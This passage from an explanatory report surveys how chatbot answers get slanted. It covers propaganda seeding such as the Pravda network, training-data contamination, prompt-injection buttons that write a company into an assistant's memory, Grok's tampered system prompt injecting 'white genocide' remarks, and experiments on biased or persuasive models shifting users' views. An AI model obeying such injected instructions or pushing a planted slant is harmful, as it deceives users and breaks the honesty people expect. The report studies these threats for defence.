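Waight and colleagues then asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in Chinese and English. For questions about China, human raters judged the Chinese answer to be more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For other questions, the rate was close to 50%. The results were similar when the team repeated the comparison with the newest models available in 2026. Across 37 countries, models also tended to favour the government more in the local language if the country had less press freedom. This is only a correlation, and Chinese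 text in general may be more favourable to China than English text is. The slant still resembles one triggered by a topic, because it appears when someone asks about a particular government in a particular language.

A model can also be slanted when its developer releases it. The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* reports on an audit of five Chinese models by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. When asked about ten false claims from state-affiliated media, the models repeated them or failed to correct them 60% of the time. The audit doesn't show why. Chinese training data, deliberate tuning or added instructions could each produce these answers, and only deliberate tuning would count as planting an opinion.

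### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots from outside is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. A chatbot can find these articles through a web search while it answers, or a developer can include them in training data, though only the latter would be data poisoning.

Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, reported for NewsGuard that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time. Later audits produced very different results.

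In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put 13 prompts to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported a false claim and 8% cited a Pravda site. Only four answers (1%) used a Pravda link to support a false claim. The researchers criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting claims that the chatbots had flagged as disinformation.

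A much larger audit, *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), also found low rates. The researchers asked five leading models 6,000 questions and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions came from the propaganda itself, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the disinformation research group GDI, reports that Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70% of answers. GDI chose topics with little or no mainstream coverage.

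| Audit | Questions | Answers that repeated the claims |
|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez | False claims spread by the Pravda network | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues | Widely debunked claims and very specific ones | 5% |
| Greene and Shapiro | Drawn from propaganda and from ordinary news | Under 10% |
| GDI | Contested topics that the mainstream press hardly covers | 70–71% |

The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference, though the audits also used different models and scoring rules. In the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, the 34 answers that cited Pravda sites came from narrow prompts about details that reputable outlets hadn't covered. They conclude that these "data voids", not manipulation, explain the citations. But the two explanations are compatible, because someone who wants to influence a chatbot can pick or invent a subject that nobody else writes about and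 then publish the only articles on it.

For *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies collected 18,263 answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 election. Answers cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states 34.6% of the time in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most of the rest were to Russia's official media and institutions. The answers were generally factual, and the rate didn't rise before the vote, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources.

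#### Has any of it reached the training data?

Pages from the Pravda network have reached Common Crawl, a major source of training data. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, counted 37 pages from the network's English site there in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The network owns its sites, so unlike the commenters in Graf and colleagues' estimate, it doesn't have to find pages that accept its text.

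DFRLab looked for propaganda in Llama 3.1 405B by giving the model the opening of an article and checking whether it wrote the rest. The model reproduced, almost word for word, an article by the Russian broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. The test couldn't cover the Pravda network, because most of its articles appeared after December 2023, when the model's training data ends.

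Common Crawl also contained nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site that was part of another Russian operation, but the model couldn't reproduce any of the text that DFRLab tried. DFRLab says the Pravda pages will "almost certainly" skew future models. That goes further than these tests support, partly because a model can remember an article without adopting its opinion.

Commercial text also got into the training data. A network of Chinese public relations firms ran sites whose news pages, like most web adverts, appeared empty to the crawler, but the crawler could read the firms' paid press releases. When given the name of one company, the model reliably supplied its phone number and web address. This falls short of recommending the company to someone who hadn't asked about it, but it shows that a paid announcement can end up in a model's weights.

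### Companies that want assistants to recommend them

Businesses have tried to achieve the same result as entity injection without changing a model's training. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (2026) describes web pages with a button for summarising the page with AI. The button opens the visitor's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant saves this to its memory, it may favour the company in later conversations.

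The method is therefore prompt injection followed by stored memory. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such requests from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All the companies were real businesses, and free tools let website owners add such a button easily. These figures count attempts and do not measure how many recommendations changed. Microsoft says that the effect varied between assistants and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour it had seen in Copilot.

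A Chinese broadcaster tested a different route, publishing articles on the web, and found that models' answers changed. Cheng (2026), in *Experts raise alarm on AI data poisoning*, reports that journalists at China Media Group invented a smart wristband with impossible features and used a marketing service to publish more than a dozen promotional articles about it. Within hours, two mainstream AI models were recommending the wristband to people who asked about smart wearable devices.

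An invented product makes a good test, because a clean model would never name it. The models named the product within hours of the articles' appearance, too soon for retraining, so they must have found the articles by searching. Cheng calls this "data poisoning", but it doesn't fit the definition used here, because the models didn't change. Cheng also doesn't report how many questions the journalists asked, so the success rate is unknown.

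### Grok's remarks about South Africa

For several hours in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked Grok for a player's statistics and got them, followed by a monologue about attacks on white farmers. AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) reports another case in which a user had asked how many times the television channel HBO had changed its name.

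Grok's maker, xAI, said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Because the change was an instruction in the prompt, xAI could undo it by restoring the old text. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company said that the change had bypassed its normal review and promised checks to stop employees from doing this again.

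The result looked much like steering without a trigger, and people noticed it within hours because the remarks had nothing to do with their questions. If the instruction had applied only to questions about South Africa and had asked for a mild slant, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer. The incident also shows that a company's own staff can be the attackers, with or without the company's approval.

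### Why use a cheaper route?

An attacker who poisons training data has to wait for a developer to collect the data, train a model and release it. The attacker can't be sure that the poison will survive filtering and later training, and can't correct a mistake afterwards. Articles published on the web to influence chatbots can take effect within hours and work on several companies' chatbots at once, and the attacker can revise them whenever the campaign changes. Steering answers is even easier for a chatbot maker who controls the system prompt, and for a company that resells access to someone else's model, because the reseller can edit both the user's requests and the model's answers.

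The main advantages of a backdoor over other ways of steering a model's answers are that it lasts longer and is harder to detect. A developer can block a website, a user can delete a saved memory, and xAI could restore an altered prompt. A planted opinion works without a web search and leaves no suspicious source for a reader to check. It can also pass to models that other people build from the steered one. These advantages matter most for models that people download and run themselves, because the attacker has no access to them after installation. They probably don't justify the effort for an advertiser who only wants to sell a product this month.

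### Do slanted answers change what people think?

In the main experiments on readers, researchers instructed ordinary models to be biased instead of using backdoored ones. Readers only see the answers, so this difference matters less than how strong the slant was and how people encountered it.

In an early experiment, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society (*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, 2023). Some wrote alone, while others got suggestions from a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set up to argue for one side. People with a biased assistant were about twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. A survey afterwards found that their own opinions had also moved towards the assistant's, and that most hadn't noticed it was biased.

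The earlier study used GPT-3, which is now a very old model. In a follow-up, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (2024), Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total. Participants' opinions again moved towards the assistant's, and warning them about the bias before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift. This suggests that the effect doesn't depend on people being unaware of the bias, so a general notice that a chatbot may be biased might do little to protect users of a steered one.

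These experiments resemble stance steering because the task was ordinary and most people missed the bias. But people put the assistant's words into their own posts, which may change their minds more than reading an answer would. The assistant also pushed one side consistently, unlike the steered Alpaca.

Fisher and colleagues (2025) came closer to normal chatbot use in *Biased LLMs Can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 299 Democrats and Republicans and gave each person a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. In one task, people formed opinions on little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. In the other, they played a mayor and divided money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Participants could ask the chatbot whatever they liked.

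People who used a biased chatbot were more likely to move towards its side in both tasks, even if they supported the other party. Those who said they knew more about AI moved slightly less. Because the topics were unfamiliar, the experiment is a good model of an attack on a new company or a local politician, where readers have no settled view, but a poorer model of an attack on Biden. The chatbots also had hidden instructions to answer as committed partisans, so the slant was stronger than a careful attacker would choose.

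#### Adverts inside answers

The experiment closest to entity injection is *GenAI Advertising* (2024) by Tang, Sun and colleagues. They built a chatbot that worked product adverts into its answers and tested it on 179 people, split into groups that got no adverts, unlabelled adverts or labelled adverts. People had trouble spotting the adverts and rated the answers with unlabelled adverts higher. Once they learned about the adverts, they called them manipulative and intrusive.

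This supports the worry that readers won't notice a planted brand if it suits the question. However, the adverts were matched to each user, which a backdoor planted months earlier couldn't do. The results cover what people noticed and how they rated the answers, but not whether anyone would have bought the products.

#### Chatbots that openly argue

Larger experiments have measured how far a model can shift people's views when it tries to persuade them. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–AI Dialogues* (2025), Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had 2,306 Americans talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In similar experiments in Canada and Poland, opposition voters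 moved by about 10 points.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes a language model persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A dishonest developer could use this kind of training, but readers or fact-checkers might catch any false claims that resulted.

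In both studies, the model argued for a position throughout a conversation about that position. A steered model might add one critical sentence to an answer about a health plan, so its effect per answer is probably much smaller. But people who know they are hearing an argument can resist it, and users of a steered model may read dozens of its answers over a year. Neither study shows how such small effects accumulate.

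Small effects are also expensive to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, a simple comparison of two groups needs about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each group, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their opinions. If $\sigma$ is 25 points on a 100-point scale, about 610 people per group are enough to detect a four-point shift, but a one-point shift takes about 9,800. Asking people for their opinions both before and after they read the answers would reduce these numbers. An experiment of that size could give one group a clean model's answers and the other a steered model's answers to the same everyday questions, then survey both groups again a few weeks later.
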